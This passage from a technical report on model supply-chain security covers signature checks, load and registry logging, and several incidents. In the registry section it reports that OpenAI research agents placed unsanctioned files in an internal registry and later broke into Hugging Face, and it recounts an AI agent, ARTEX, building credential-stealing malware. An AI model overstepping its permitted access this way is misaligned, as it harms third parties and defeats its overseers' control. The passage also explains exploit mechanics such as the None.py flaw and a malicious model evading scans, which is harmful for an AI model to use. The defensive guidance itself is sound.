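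On the other two paths, the helper runs only after the admission check has finished. The check could look up what "main" points to at that moment, but the name may point elsewhere by the time the download begins. Only the helper receives the downloaded bytes, so Kliukovkin wants the verification done there.

A company could avoid the problem and also gain speed by packing its models into images. In Kliukovkin's tests with a 140 GB model, a new server was ready in 11.7 seconds if the machine already had the image attached as a disk. It took 40.7 minutes with cloud storage, which required a fresh download each time. The first delivery of an image was slower, taking about 76 minutes compared with 39, because the runtime writes the data to disk twice. Kliukovkin wrote the code for the disk method, and KServe has adopted it.

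For models that remain ordinary files, Kliukovkin has proposed adding digest pinning and OMS verification to the download helper. KServe's developers were still reviewing this design in July 2026. The first version would not cover container images that the helper unpacks, and admission checks cannot cover them either.

### Enforce mode and warn mode

Under Kliukovkin's proposal, enforce mode blocks the pod even if the verifier cannot complete the check because the signature is missing, the trust root is unreachable or the program crashed.

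This strictness is needed even when the cause could be a network fault, because a softer rule would be easy to defeat. An attacker who can replace version 7 in a storage bucket can also delete model.sig from it. If the system refused invalid signatures but tolerated missing ones, the attacker would delete the signature. Similarly, if it tolerated an unreachable trust root or a crash during the check, an attacker who could block the connection or provoke the crash could bypass verification.

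In enforce mode, an attacker can therefore stop new copies of the server from starting by deleting one small file. Kliukovkin accepts this trade-off as correct because an outage does less harm than running unverified weights. An ordinary failure of the signing infrastructure could also stop new copies from starting, perhaps when the company needs more of them to handle a surge of users. Clusters without internet access can use keys or certificates with a private trust root, and Sigstore's program also works with a company's own certificate authority and log.

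Warn mode reports the failure through a status message, an event and a metric. It provides no protection, because the altered model is already answering users by the time somebody reads the report. Kliukovkin treats warn mode as a temporary stage, with a deadline, for companies that have many unsigned models and want to see what enforcement would block.

The proposed policy sets a default mode for the whole cluster and allows a different mode for each namespace, a division of the cluster that often belongs to one team. Only cluster administrators could change the mode, since a team might otherwise switch itself to warn mode to get past a failed check. The company should log every mode change. It should also record the mode in each verification event, because a failed check blocks the pod in enforce mode but lets it run in warn mode.

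### The cost of checking a large model

Computing digests takes time, and operators may be tempted to turn off a slow check. Kliukovkin measured how long SHA-256 takes with local storage.

| Model size | Download without hashing | Hashing during the download | Hashing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 s | 190.4 s (+0.05%) | 203.6 s (+7.0%) |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 s | 2,219.8 s (under 0.1% difference) | 3,406.8 s (+53.4%) |

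During a download, the processor can hash each piece before the next one arrives, so hashing adds almost no time. Hashing afterwards means reading the files a second time. The test machine had 32 GB of memory, enough to keep a 14 GB model in memory after the download, and version 7 would have added about 13 seconds. A 140 GB model did not fit, so the machine had to read it from disk again, which added almost 20 minutes.

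These results depend partly on the test's slow disk, which could write about 131 MB per second. Gan and Ghodsi found that the slowest algorithm they tested took 26 seconds on an ordinary processor to hash GPT2-XL, which has over 1.6 billion weights. At four bytes per weight, that is roughly 250 MB per second, so a slow algorithm could delay the download on a much faster disk and network. Kliukovkin also did not measure the time needed to check the signature itself. That check may involve contacting outside servers, but the time it takes does not grow with the size of the model.

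Hashing during the download covers only the bytes as they arrive, while CoSAI's second check, just before loading, would cover the bytes on disk. Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry system computes the digests on the graphics processor as the weights enter its memory. For models, this ran up to 269 times as fast as the CPU-based method they compared it with. It would catch a change to the weights on disk, but the chat template and configuration do not normally go to the graphics processor and would need a separate check.

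### The Sigstore validation operator

A company that does not want to wait for KServe can install the model validation operator, a separate program introduced in Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*. The operator watches for new pods with a particular label and adds a small container to each one, which must finish before the main server can start. This container runs the OMS verifier on the model's files, using a signer and a signature path that the company has configured.

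If verification fails, the added container exits with an error and the pod doesn't start. Staff see a pod stuck in its initialisation phase, which can also happen when a disk is missing or a program runs out of memory. The reason is in the container's output, which Kubernetes normally discards when it removes the pod, so the company should copy that output to a central log straight away. Kubernetes may also restart the failed container repeatedly, so one altered file can produce dozens of identical events. The pod's identifier and the observed digest can help to group them.

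A pod without the label starts without a signature check, and no failure appears. Adding the label later has no effect until Kubernetes recreates the pod. To find unchecked servers, the company can compare its list of started model servers with its verification events and investigate any server that has no matching event.

The operator and Kliukovkin's KServe proposal both block the pod, but they have access to different information. KServe's helper has the download address, and the proposal would let it hash the bytes as they download. The operator works with any serving platform, but it can check only files already on an attached disk, so it has to read them in a separate pass. Kliukovkin adds that the operator has no digest pinning, which leaves it open to the substitution of version 5 for version 7. However, the operator has an experimental mode that keeps checking the files while the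 server runs, which the proposal leaves for later.

Sigstore described the first release as an alpha and a proof of concept, supporting only one verification policy per namespace. Red Hat sells a version with its own software. In August 2026, Red Hat's *RHSA 2026:50911* (2026) still listed this version as a "Tech Preview", a release for early testing.

### Why the algorithm belongs in the record

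All these checks depend on nobody being able to forge a signature without the private key. Whether that holds depends on the mathematics of the signature algorithm, so it can fail for one algorithm and hold for others. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, reported that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They said that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards cover methods designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and both companies plan to move their own systems to them in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

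A company cannot tell from the statement whether the signatures on its models are affected. If researchers or officials later name an algorithm, the company will need to know at once which models rely on it. If every verification event records the algorithm, the company can search for it, find the models and sign them again with another method. Otherwise, staff would have to find and open each signature file, including those for models the company has since deleted.

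If an algorithm fails, the record also helps with older signatures. An attacker who could forge the company's signature could produce a false version 7 that passes steps 4 and 5 of the check without stealing anything. A digest the company recorded before the weakness became known would still distinguish the genuine files from the forgery, as long as the digest algorithm remained sound, so the event lists the signature and digest algorithms separately. The certificate authority and the transparency log also sign their own records, possibly with other algorithms, so the company should keep a copy of the whole signature file.

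In a signature-check log, the exact name of the algorithm matters more than its general type. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature method. No production system was affected, but someone reading a log that recorded only "post-quantum" could not have told a HAWK signature from one made with a method that the attack leaves intact.

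## What should be recorded when a model is loaded?

A signature check ends before the server opens the model's files. Loading can run code that came with the model, so the load record has to cover that code as well as the files the server read.

### How loading can run code

A pickle file runs code by using some instructions to look up functions by name and others to call them. In an ordinary file from PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, these functions rebuild tables of weights. An attacker can instead write a file that looks up and calls "system", which passes commands to the operating system.

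A model can also come with ordinary Python files. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, has built-in code for many model designs, but some repositories need their own. Such a repository names the extra file in its configuration, as *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes. Diffusers should refuse to import the file unless the user sets trust_remote_code to true, and show an error message with the location of the code so the user can inspect it first.

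Weight-only formats are safer. Safetensors, the format of version 7, stores only numbers with their names and shapes, so loading the file doesn't run any code from it. PyTorch can also read pickle files in a restricted mode called weights_only, the default since PyTorch 2.6, which permits only the functions needed to load weights.

These formats protect only part of the artifact. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that the user still has to get the model's architecture, custom layers and preprocessing code from somewhere. The chat template, a small program in a language called Jinja, is also a risk. If the server runs it outside a sandbox (a restricted environment), a malicious template may be able to run Python code.

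### The load event

For a normal load of version 7, the serving program might write this event:

```
event                  model_load
started                2026-03-05 08:11:42 UTC
finished               2026-03-05 08:12:31 UTC
model                  support-model, version 7
model digest           7be1 (computed at load)
verification           event v-2207, passed
requester              pod serve-51d8 on gpu-node-30
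container              c-90e4
process                17
server image           digest 4f6c
python                 3.12.9
torch                  2.9.1
transformers           5.0.0
weights format         safetensors
pickle files opened    none
weights_only           true (library default)
trust_remote_code      false (server configuration)
code files imported    none
chat template          1c7e, sandboxed
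result                 success
```

The program should write the first part of the event before it opens any model file, and the rest when loading finishes. Malicious code in a file can crash the server or stop it from logging anything more. The first part of the event may then be the only sign that the load took place.

The program computed the digest itself instead of copying it from the verification event, so the load event would also reveal a change made after the signature check.

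The event records the value in force for each safety setting and where that value came from. If a script doesn't mention weights_only, PyTorch 2.6 uses the restricted mode but PyTorch 2.5 does not, so the script alone doesn't show which mode was used. Users also turn the restricted mode off because it rejects many harmless files. In a test by Digregorio and colleagues, it rejected 117 of 275 harmless models. Much of this rejection is by design, since the mode does not support files that contain a complete model instead of only its weights.

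### When the trust check misses the code

The value of trust_remote_code shows what the user permitted, which may differ from what ran. For example, Zaban and Shani of the security company Zafran found two flaws in the Diffusers library that let a repository run code without the user's permission.

Both flaws existed because Diffusers checked for custom code and loaded it in separate steps. The download function read the configuration and stopped if it found custom code that the user had not allowed. Later, another part of the library read the configuration again from disk, worked out which file to import and imported it. If an attacker could make this later step find code that the check had missed, that code ran.

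An attacker can exploit the first flaw, CVE-2026-44827, with only a file called "None.py". When a user does not ask for a custom pipeline (the code that connects a model's parts), Python represents the missing choice as "None". The later step added ".py" to this value and imported any file called "None.py". The check did not build the name the same way, so it found no custom code. The attacker's file can build on a genuine pipeline so that the model still generates images, and the attacker does not need to change the configuration.

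The second flaw, CVE-2026-45804, arose because Diffusers requested the configuration first and the rest of the repository afterwards, and each request looked up the newest commit. In local tests, an attacker had about 0.3 seconds between the two requests to add malicious code. An attacker could not reliably target a particular download, but the owner of a popular repository could catch a small share of users by repeatedly adding and removing the code. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Diffusers package* (2026) describes the result as silent, because the load succeeds and returns a working pipeline.

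GitHub user Vancir reported three related flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*, an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, traces all three to the check being in the download function instead of the step that loads the code. In one, the model came from one repository and the code from another, and Diffusers searched for the code file in the wrong repository. The other two affected models already on the user's disk. Diffusers had nothing to download, so it never ran the check. A company that copies models to its own storage and loads them from there would have been exposed to these two.

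Hugging Face fixed this in Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026, by moving the check to the point where the library loads code. Requesting a fixed revision also prevents the timing attack, because both requests then return the same commit, but it does not help if that commit already contains None.py.

With any of these flaws, a log of the settings alone would show trust_remote_code as false and the load as successful. The load event needs the imported files as well:

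```
trust_remote_code      false (library default)
code files imported    None.py, digest 83b1
result                 success
```

The first two lines contradict each other, which reveals the attack. The digest matters because the attacker may have removed the file from the hub before anybody looks for it.

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models, has a similar flaw that affects users who have allowed custom code. It normally stores the commit from which it read the configuration, but some loading paths do not pass that commit on, so the library may fetch the code from a newer one. Transformers prints a warning and runs the code anyway. The load event should therefore record the revision of each code file separately, and the company should also collect the library's warnings.

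### The same files with different software

Whether a malicious file works can depend on the installed software. None.py runs under an old version of Diffusers but fails under 0.38.0, even though the file's digest is the same. This is one reason to record library versions with every load.

Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, tested a small Python library that makes such a comparison before loading. When a user saves a model, Modelstamp writes a second file with the model's SHA-256 digest, the Python version and the versions of relevant packages. Before the next load, it checks the digest and compares the recorded versions with those installed. A check after loading could be too late, because a pickle file can run code as it loads.

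Dhekne saved models in one environment and checked them in another, in 14 combinations. Modelstamp reported the expected differences every time. It flagged a change in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, from version 1.5.1 to 1.5.2, but not simultaneous changes to six unrelated packages. The tests checked whether the program followed its own rules, so they don't measure how often it would detect differences in practice.

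In eight further tests of tampering, Modelstamp rejected four changes, including an altered model and a replacement signed with an untrusted key. It accepted the other four, as expected from its design, including an older model with its original, valid record and a fake model signed by someone who held the company's shared key.

Checking took 0.032 seconds for a 10 MiB file and 3.334 seconds for 1 GiB, or about 307 MiB per second for the larger file. At that speed, version 7 would take about 43 seconds. But the example company could not use Modelstamp unchanged. Modelstamp's package list covers libraries such as scikit-learn and XGBoost but not PyTorch, and it does not record graphics drivers. By default, it also still loads the model after reporting a version difference.

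### Records from Python and the operating system

The serving program can log only what it notices. The company can get further evidence from Python and from the operating system.

| Record | What it contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Load event | Model digest, format, safety settings, imported code files | Code that the loader did not notice, and scripts that a user runs directly |
| Python audit events | Function lookups in pickle files, code execution, and Python's file, process and network operations | Machine code that calls the operating system directly, and anything after an attacker disables the hook |
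| Operating-system records | Child processes, opened files and network connections, whatever program caused them | Which model file caused the action, and the content of encrypted traffic |

Python's audit events come from PEP 578, a proposal by Steve Dower that Python adopted in version 3.8. It lets a company install an audit hook, a function that Python calls just before a sensitive operation. The hook can log the operation or stop it by raising an error. For model loading, five events are especially useful:

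| Event | When Python raises it | Details |
|---|---|---|
| pickle.find_class | A pickle file looks up a function or class | Its module and name |
| exec | Python is about to run compiled code | The code, including the name of its source file |
| open | Python opens a file | The path and whether it is for reading or writing |
| subprocess.Popen | Python starts another program | The program and its arguments |
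| socket.connect | Python opens a network connection | The destination address |

For an ordinary PyTorch file, the pickle event might contain "_rebuild_tensor_v2" from PyTorch's own code. For a malicious file, it might contain "system" from "posix", the module behind many of Python's operating-system functions on Linux. The exec event would have revealed None.py, because Python raises that event whichever part of Diffusers loaded the file.

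An audit hook runs in the same process as the malicious code, and Python's documentation warns that such code can easily disable or bypass a hook added from within Python. A hook written in C and installed before Python starts is harder to remove. With either kind of hook, the company should send each event to another machine immediately. Python raises the pickle event before the attacker's function runs, so its log entry will survive even if the function then disables the hook.

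Records from the operating system are more independent. A program must make a system call, a request to the core of the operating system, whenever it opens a file, contacts another machine or starts a process. Digregorio and colleagues prefer to monitor these calls because an attacker can manipulate monitoring inside a machine-learning framework. One known flaw let a malicious model turn off Keras's safe mode during loading by using Keras's own functions.

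Operating-system records also cover attacks that bypass the loader. The fake Privacy Filter that HiddenLayer found came with instructions telling users to run a script themselves, which would produce no load event. The company should record opened files as well as child processes, since an attacker can read a secret without starting a program. Elastic Security Labs lists file disclosure through a dataset pipeline among the ways attackers got into Hugging Face in July 2026.

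### A credential stealer on Hugging Face

On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", which contained a program that steals credentials instead of a language model. The security company JFrog discovered it, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes JFrog's findings.

The repository could run its code in several ways. The configuration pointed to malicious Python files, which ran if the user had set trust_remote_code to true. Two pickle files contained the same program, and the chat template was designed to escape from Jinja's sandbox. PyTorch's restricted mode would have blocked the pickle files, and Transformers would have blocked the template.

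The program collected environment variables, where operators often keep passwords, and the token that lets a container act within its Kubernetes cluster. It then uploaded them as a new file to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX had built and tested the model. Fourteen seconds after publication, the program ran on the agent's own machine and uploaded the agent's API key and database password.

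Five hours later, the same account published "mistral-7b-utterance". This repository had no weights, so it contained no pickle file for a scanner to detect, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

The Python files ran before the library read any weights. A load from the second repository could therefore fail because there were no weights, after the program had stolen the credentials. A company that logged only successful loads would have had no record of that load.

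Operating-system records would show the program opening "/proc/1/environ", which holds the environment variables of the container's first process. Loading version 7 does not require that file. But a program can read its own environment variables from memory without a system call, so stealing those might leave no trace until the program uploads them.

The upload would be easy to overlook because servers that download models contact Hugging Face all the time. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a similar case, in which the operator of a malicious JavaScript package stored stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets. The network log should therefore distinguish uploads from downloads as well as record the destination address. ThreatRoundup recommends letting model servers download from Hugging Face while blocking uploads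 at the proxy, which again requires decrypting the traffic.

### What an ordinary load looks like

Operating-system records are useful only if staff can tell normal activity from suspicious activity. This is hard for most software because different programs legitimately do very different things. Digregorio and colleagues argue that models are more predictable because thousands of them load through the same framework and need the machine to perform the same few actions.

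They tested this idea with a program called RE-MOAT, which watches a model's system calls and reports any action outside a list of expected ones. To build the lists, they ran 600 harmless models they generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and checked each new kind of action by hand. Every combination of framework and phase, such as loading in PyTorch, has its own list of 4 to 21 entries.

RE-MOAT starts monitoring just before the model loads and stops just after. The timing matters because libraries also open files and connections as they start up. An older tool, ModelTracer, flagged a harmless model because a library checked the network during loading. RE-MOAT avoided this false alarm by importing the libraries first. The example company can similarly import its libraries before the load event's start time, then use the event's process number and times to select the matching system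 calls.

RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks in the study, including four that used a previously undisclosed flaw. The researchers then ran it on 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious. The researchers did not inspect the files it passed, so the number of malicious files it missed is unknown. They also excluded 10,815 files that needed additional libraries.

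On a separate set of 334 models, RE-MOAT made no errors by the researchers' own definition of an attack, but it missed 21 of the 80 models that an earlier study had labeled malicious. Most of those 21 only printed a message, which the researchers do not consider an attack on the machine.

On a laptop, RE-MOAT added at most about 2.3 seconds of setup and 3.2 seconds of tracing. It pauses the model at every system call, so the researchers recommend it for scanning models before use. For live servers, they suggest eBPF, a Linux feature that causes less delay by running small monitoring programs inside the operating system's core. The security tool Falco can collect records this way, but it does not separate loading from other phases.

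A malicious model could try to detect the monitoring and behave normally during a scan. RE-MOAT has no defence against this, though the researchers know of no such model in circulation. Other attacks begin only after loading. In four of the demonstrations, TensorFlow models carried out their attacks when they processed an input, and one of these models sent a private file to the attacker's server. The company should therefore keep collecting operating-system records while the model is in use. The volume of records should be manageable, because the arithmetic that produces an answer makes no system calls.

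## What should be recorded when a model registry changes?

An attacker can change what the cluster runs by editing the registry entry for version 7 or by overwriting the files it points to. The company therefore needs to record every write to the registry and to the storage behind it.

### Seven kinds of write

Servers often request a model by an alias, a name such as "production" that points to one version. *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog*, a guide to the model registry of the data-platform company Databricks, uses the alias "Champion" as an example. An attacker who points the alias to a different version can change the model in use without altering any file. Some registries also give each version a stage, such as "development" or "production".

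| Write | Ordinary reason | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| New version | A training job finished | A poisoned model that somebody uploaded by hand under the next free number |
| Replaced or added file | Somebody corrected the configuration | Different weights under the same version number and approval |
| Moved alias or stage | The company released a new version | A return to a withdrawn version with a known flaw |
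| Changed approval | A reviewer finished testing | The release of a version that failed its tests |
| Deletion | Staff cleared out old versions | The removal of evidence after an attack |
| Changed permission | An employee joined the team | An attacker's account gaining the right to make other changes |
| Changed logging setting | The company wanted to cut its storage bill | A period in which other changes left no record |

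Adding a file to an old version can do as much harm as replacing one. PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. Seth Larson, who works on PyPI's security, explained that someone with a stolen publishing token could otherwise poison an old, stable release (quoted in Willison, 2026). PyPI knew of no such attack. The company could similarly lock version 7's folder once a reviewer has approved it. Its log should then include rejected attempts to write there.

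When a model version is deleted, the deletion event should contain a copy of the whole registry entry, including its aliases, digest, approval and storage location, because a deletion can remove more than the files. On Databricks, deleting a model version also deletes its aliases, according to Databricks' *Uc Registered Models*. If somebody deleted version 7, the registry would no longer show that the alias "production" had pointed to it.

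The event recorded for an approval change should name the field that changed, because one model version can have several approval statuses. SageMaker, the machine-learning platform of Amazon Web Services (AWS), sends a notice when a registered version changes. In a sample notice in AWS's *Events that Amazon SageMaker AI sends to Amazon EventBridge*, the version's approval status is "Rejected", while the status of its "Development" stage is "Approved". Someone who found only "approved" in a log could not tell which status it referred to.

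### The registry event

After training job 5521 finished, the company's release job signed the result and registered it as version 7:

```
event                registry_change
time                 2026-03-03 16:34:51 UTC
model                support-model, version 7
change               new version
actor                release-job (service account)
credential           token ID r-08
source address       10.4.2.17
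originating job      5521
old value            none
new value            folder models/support/v7, status "pending"
old digest           none
new digest           7be1
attestation          digest 52c9, signature valid
approver             none
result               success
```

Two days later, another job put the model into use:

```
event                registry_change
time                 2026-03-05 07:40:12 UTC
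model                support-model
change               moved alias "production"
actor                deploy-job (service account)
credential           token ID d-31
source address       10.4.2.40
originating job      release run 812, started by a.moreau
old value            version 6
new value            version 7
old digest           c8f3
new digest           7be1
approver             k.osei, 2026-03-04 10:05:33 UTC
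result               success
```

The event has to include the old value because a cloud provider's log may contain only the request, which has only the new value. AWS's sample record of a SageMaker call includes the user's name, the access key's identifier, the time, the network address and the requested settings, but no earlier value and no digest. It lists the container image as "kmeans:latest", a mutable reference, so even the new value does not identify the exact software. With only a log like this, an investigator who wanted to know what "production" pointed to before 5 March would need the record of the previous move. If version 6 had been in use for four months, a log that went back 90 days would no longer contain that record.

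SageMaker's change notices list the fields that changed, but the sample notice gives only their new values. It includes a digest for the container image but only a storage address for the weights. It also doesn't identify who made the change, so staff would have to find the matching call in AWS's main log.

The event records the approver separately from the actor. The deployment job moved the alias, but k.osei had approved version 7 for use. If the same person had trained, approved and released the model, the two events together would show it.

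The approval should also apply to a digest, not just a version number. If k.osei approved "version 7" and somebody then replaced the weights, the new weights would appear to be approved too. An approval of digest 7be1 would clearly not cover them.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) build on this idea in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* by proposing a "promotion gate", a checkpoint that a model must pass before it enters a trusted environment for training or deployment. The model's provenance attestations include its digest, so nobody can reuse them for other files. The gate allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records the decision. For a quarantined model, the record lists the missing claims, the scan results and what the submitter has to fix.

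Tan and colleagues' position paper reports no measured results, but they plan to measure how many harmless models the gate holds back and how often staff request exceptions. Those figures matter because a gate that quarantines too many models would give staff a reason to bypass it.

The event should record both the credential and the job that made the change, because several jobs may share one credential. According to OpenAI, many of its research workloads used the same credential for an internal package registry, where AI agents left their first unsanctioned file on 8 May 2026. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed such activity in late May and that responders traced an alert on 27 June to it, but that on-call staff let the evaluation continue. OpenAI took the registry offline on 5 July, after an outage the night before,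 and stopped giving new workloads the shared credential. Its agents broke into Hugging Face days later.

### How weights can change without a registry event

Suppose the example company uses SageMaker's registry and keeps its model files in S3, AWS's storage service. The person who edited version 7's chat template on 9 March needed only write access to the storage bucket and never contacted the registry. Version 7's registry entry is still marked "approved" and still lists the same folder and the digest 7be1.

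AWS has a record of the change only if the customer turned on the right setting. CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, records control-plane events by default, including every control-plane call to SageMaker. Customers can search the last 90 days of these events for free, one geographic region at a time. Reading or writing a file in S3 is a data-plane event, which CloudTrail records only if the customer turns this on and pays for it, so by default the search for 9 March would find nothing.

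Data-plane events do not appear in the 90-day history even after the company turns them on, so the company has to send them to a storage bucket or to a searchable database that AWS provides. AWS's security guidance *WKLD.07* recommends recording them for any bucket with sensitive or business-critical data. A bucket that a cluster loads its models from clearly qualifies.

The main argument against logging reads is the volume of records. AWS warns in *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects* that a busy bucket can quickly produce thousands of log entries. If the example company started forty servers and each fetched five model files and a signature, that would produce at least 240 read events. The number would be higher if the servers downloaded large files in several pieces, as programs often do.

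The company can reduce the volume with the filters that AWS's *Logging data events* describes. One filter might cover only the bucket with the models, and another only operations that write or delete. But a filter for "PutObject", the operation that uploads a file in a single request, could miss the most important files. S3 accepts at most 5 GB in such a request, and the larger weights file of version 7 is 9.9 GB, so it arrives in parts and the upload ends with "CompleteMultipartUpload" instead. A filter for all write operations would include both operations.

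Leaving out S3 read events saves the most money, but those events might be the only trace if an employee or a thief copied the weights to a private computer. The company would still know which of its servers used version 7, because the servers write load events.

With data-plane events turned on, the company could produce this record of the change on 9 March:

```
event                storage_write
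time                 2026-03-09 06:48:17 UTC
object               models/support/v7/chat_template.jinja
operation            PutObject
actor                j.lindqvist
credential           access key ID k-77
source address       203.0.113.24
originating job      none
old digest           1c7e
new digest           e402
result               success
```

Fourteen minutes later, the signature check on a new server found the same digest, e402. The storage record also shows whose account changed the template. The account's owner may not have made the change, since someone could have stolen the access key.

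Recording the two digests takes extra work because a storage log does not necessarily contain each file's SHA-256 digest. The company can look up the old digest in the signed manifest and compute the new one by running a small program on the file after every write. EventBridge, the service that carries SageMaker's notices, also receives the events that CloudTrail logs and can start such a program. If somebody overwrites the file twice in quick succession, the program may read only the second version. The bucket should therefore keep old versions of its files, and the event should include S3's identifier for the version.

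An attacker who can change the logging settings can also create a gap in the logs on purpose. They might turn off data-plane events at 02:10, replace the weights at 02:14 and turn the events back on at 02:31. The only traces would be two control-plane events for the changed setting. Each event should record the old and new settings in full, so an investigator can see which buckets went unrecorded and for how long.

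### What the main platforms record

Other platforms make the same division between management actions and stored data. The table compares four of them, using documentation from AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud (*Agent Platform audit logging information*) and Databricks (*Audit log reference*).

| Platform | What it records without setup | How long the records last | What the customer must arrange |
|---|---|---|---|
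| Amazon SageMaker | All control-plane calls, such as registering or approving a version | 90 days in the searchable history | Longer storage, and any record of reads and writes in S3 |
| Google Vertex AI | Uploads, edits, alias changes, exports and deletions of models | Google Cloud's standard period, unless the customer copies the records elsewhere | "Data Access" logs, which cover reading registry entries and reading or writing user data |
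| Azure Machine Learning | Counts of successful and failed model registrations | For detailed logs, as long as the customer's chosen store keeps them | Detailed logs of reads and writes in a registry, with the user, model name and version |
| Databricks | Registry changes, in a table of audit events | On Azure, Databricks keeps its own copy for up to a year | Access to the audit table and, on Azure, the Premium plan |

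Customers of Vertex AI, which Google now calls the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, cannot turn off its log of management actions, so even an attacker with full control of a company's account could not hide a moved alias by disabling that log. Customers can, however, turn off the "Data Access" logs. Google Cloud sometimes removes a caller's identity or network address from a log entry, which would leave the actor field incomplete. Investigators need permission to read "Data Access" entries in advance, because Google's ordinary role for viewing logs does not include those entries in their default location.

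Azure's automatic counts can show that three models were registered in an hour, but not which models they were or who registered them. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning as an Event Grid source* describes a notice that other programs can receive whenever somebody registers a model or a new version. It lists a similar notice for deployments but none for editing or deleting a model, so a company that relied on these notices would learn that somebody had registered version 7 but not that somebody had later deleted it.

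Databricks customers on Azure can read their audit events in the audit table or in Azure's own logging service. The table is the better source because, according to Microsoft's *Diagnostic log reference*, it contains all of the listed events, while the logging service omits some services and all account-level events. On AWS, Databricks still labels the table a "Public Preview". Databricks keeps its one-year copy for security and fraud analysis, so the company should not treat it as its own archive.

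MLflow, an open-source program for tracking training runs and registering models, can use Databricks as its registry, and Databricks then records the changes. If the company runs its own MLflow server, CloudTrail and similar services do not record the calls to it, because they are ordinary web requests to the company's own program. The company has to record them itself, at the server or at a proxy in front of it. The company should also require individual logins, or the record will identify users only by network address.

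On Hugging Face, each change to a model's files is a Git commit. If somebody replaces the chat template, the repository's history contains both the old file and the new one, which is more than a default SageMaker setup offers. But if the owner deletes the repository, its history is deleted too. The history also covers only files, so a change to who can write to the repository needs a separate record.

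### Matching each write to a build

A registry event can be complete even when the change is illegitimate. If an attacker steals the release job's token and registers a poisoned model as version 8, the event will show the usual actor and a valid credential. The company can expose the fraud by checking whether the files came from one of its own builds. For a model, a build may be a training run, a conversion or a job that packages the finished files.

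For version 7, the comparison has five steps:

1. Take the digest 7be1 from the registry event.
2. Find the provenance attestation for 7be1 and check who signed it.
3. Look up job 5521, which the attestation names, in the training system's own log, and confirm that it finished before the registration.
4. Compare 7be1 with the digest that the job logged for its output.
5. Check that the job's inputs were the expected ones: base model revision a41c, the dataset with digest c90d and a known commit of the training code.

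If the training system has no record of the job, somebody uploaded the files by another route. That may have been an engineer in a hurry, so the company should require a written reason for any manual upload. If the job exists but the digests differ, the files changed between training and registration. Either an undocumented conversion or an attack would explain this.

Each completed release job should also be checked for a matching registry entry. A missing entry may mean that an upload failed or that somebody deleted the entry.

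Some registries store the name of the job. SageMaker's change notice has a field for the pipeline run that generated a version, and Databricks shows which training run produced a model. These fields save time, but they don't prove where a model came from. In SageMaker, whoever registers the model supplies the name of the pipeline run, so an attacker could enter a genuine one. Step 3 therefore relies on the training system's log, because the attacker would have to break into that system too to make the two records agree.

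A poisoned model from a hijacked release job can pass the first four steps. Step 5 may reveal an unfamiliar dataset or commit, but it will not help if the attacker altered the files inside the job and left its recorded inputs unchanged.

### LiteLLM's releases without a build

In March 2026, attackers published two releases of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling AI models, without a matching build. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner in the release pipeline. The pipeline did not pin Trivy's version, and a compromised copy ran during a scan. All steps of the pipeline shared one environment that contained long-lived publishing credentials, so the scanner could read those for PyPI.

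LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that, on the initial evidence, the attackers then bypassed the pipeline and uploaded their packages straight to PyPI. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. Both contained a program that stole credentials. LiteLLM found no malicious code in the main branch of its public repository, so users could not have detected the attack by inspecting the source code there.

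FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, noticed that version 1.82.8 had no corresponding tag or release on GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. That mismatch existed from the moment of the upload, and a program that compared the two sites could have found it within minutes. FutureSearch instead discovered the attack by luck. Its report, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), explains that a bug made the malicious program start copies of itself until an engineer's computer crashed.

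LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, including 1 hour and 19 minutes before the first report. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI received the reports and imposed the quarantine. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in that time, and estimates that 40 to 50 percent of all LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest.

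LiteLLM then checked its earlier releases. For each one, staff downloaded the published package, computed its SHA-256 digest, searched it for signs of the attack and compared its contents with the corresponding commit. The resulting table lists 20 PyPI releases and 20 container images, each with its digest and commit, and all of them matched. The table is in effect a record of writes and builds that LiteLLM had to compile after the attack.

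Both LiteLLM and PyPI want to make this comparison routine. LiteLLM has adopted PyPI's "Trusted Publishers", which replaces permanent publishing tokens with short-lived ones. Trusted Publishers also lets PyPI publish an attestation with each release, so users can detect a release that did not come from the usual workflow. Dholakia and Jaff planned to sign releases so that users could detect later changes, such as a version tag moved to different files. LiteLLM now signs its container images.

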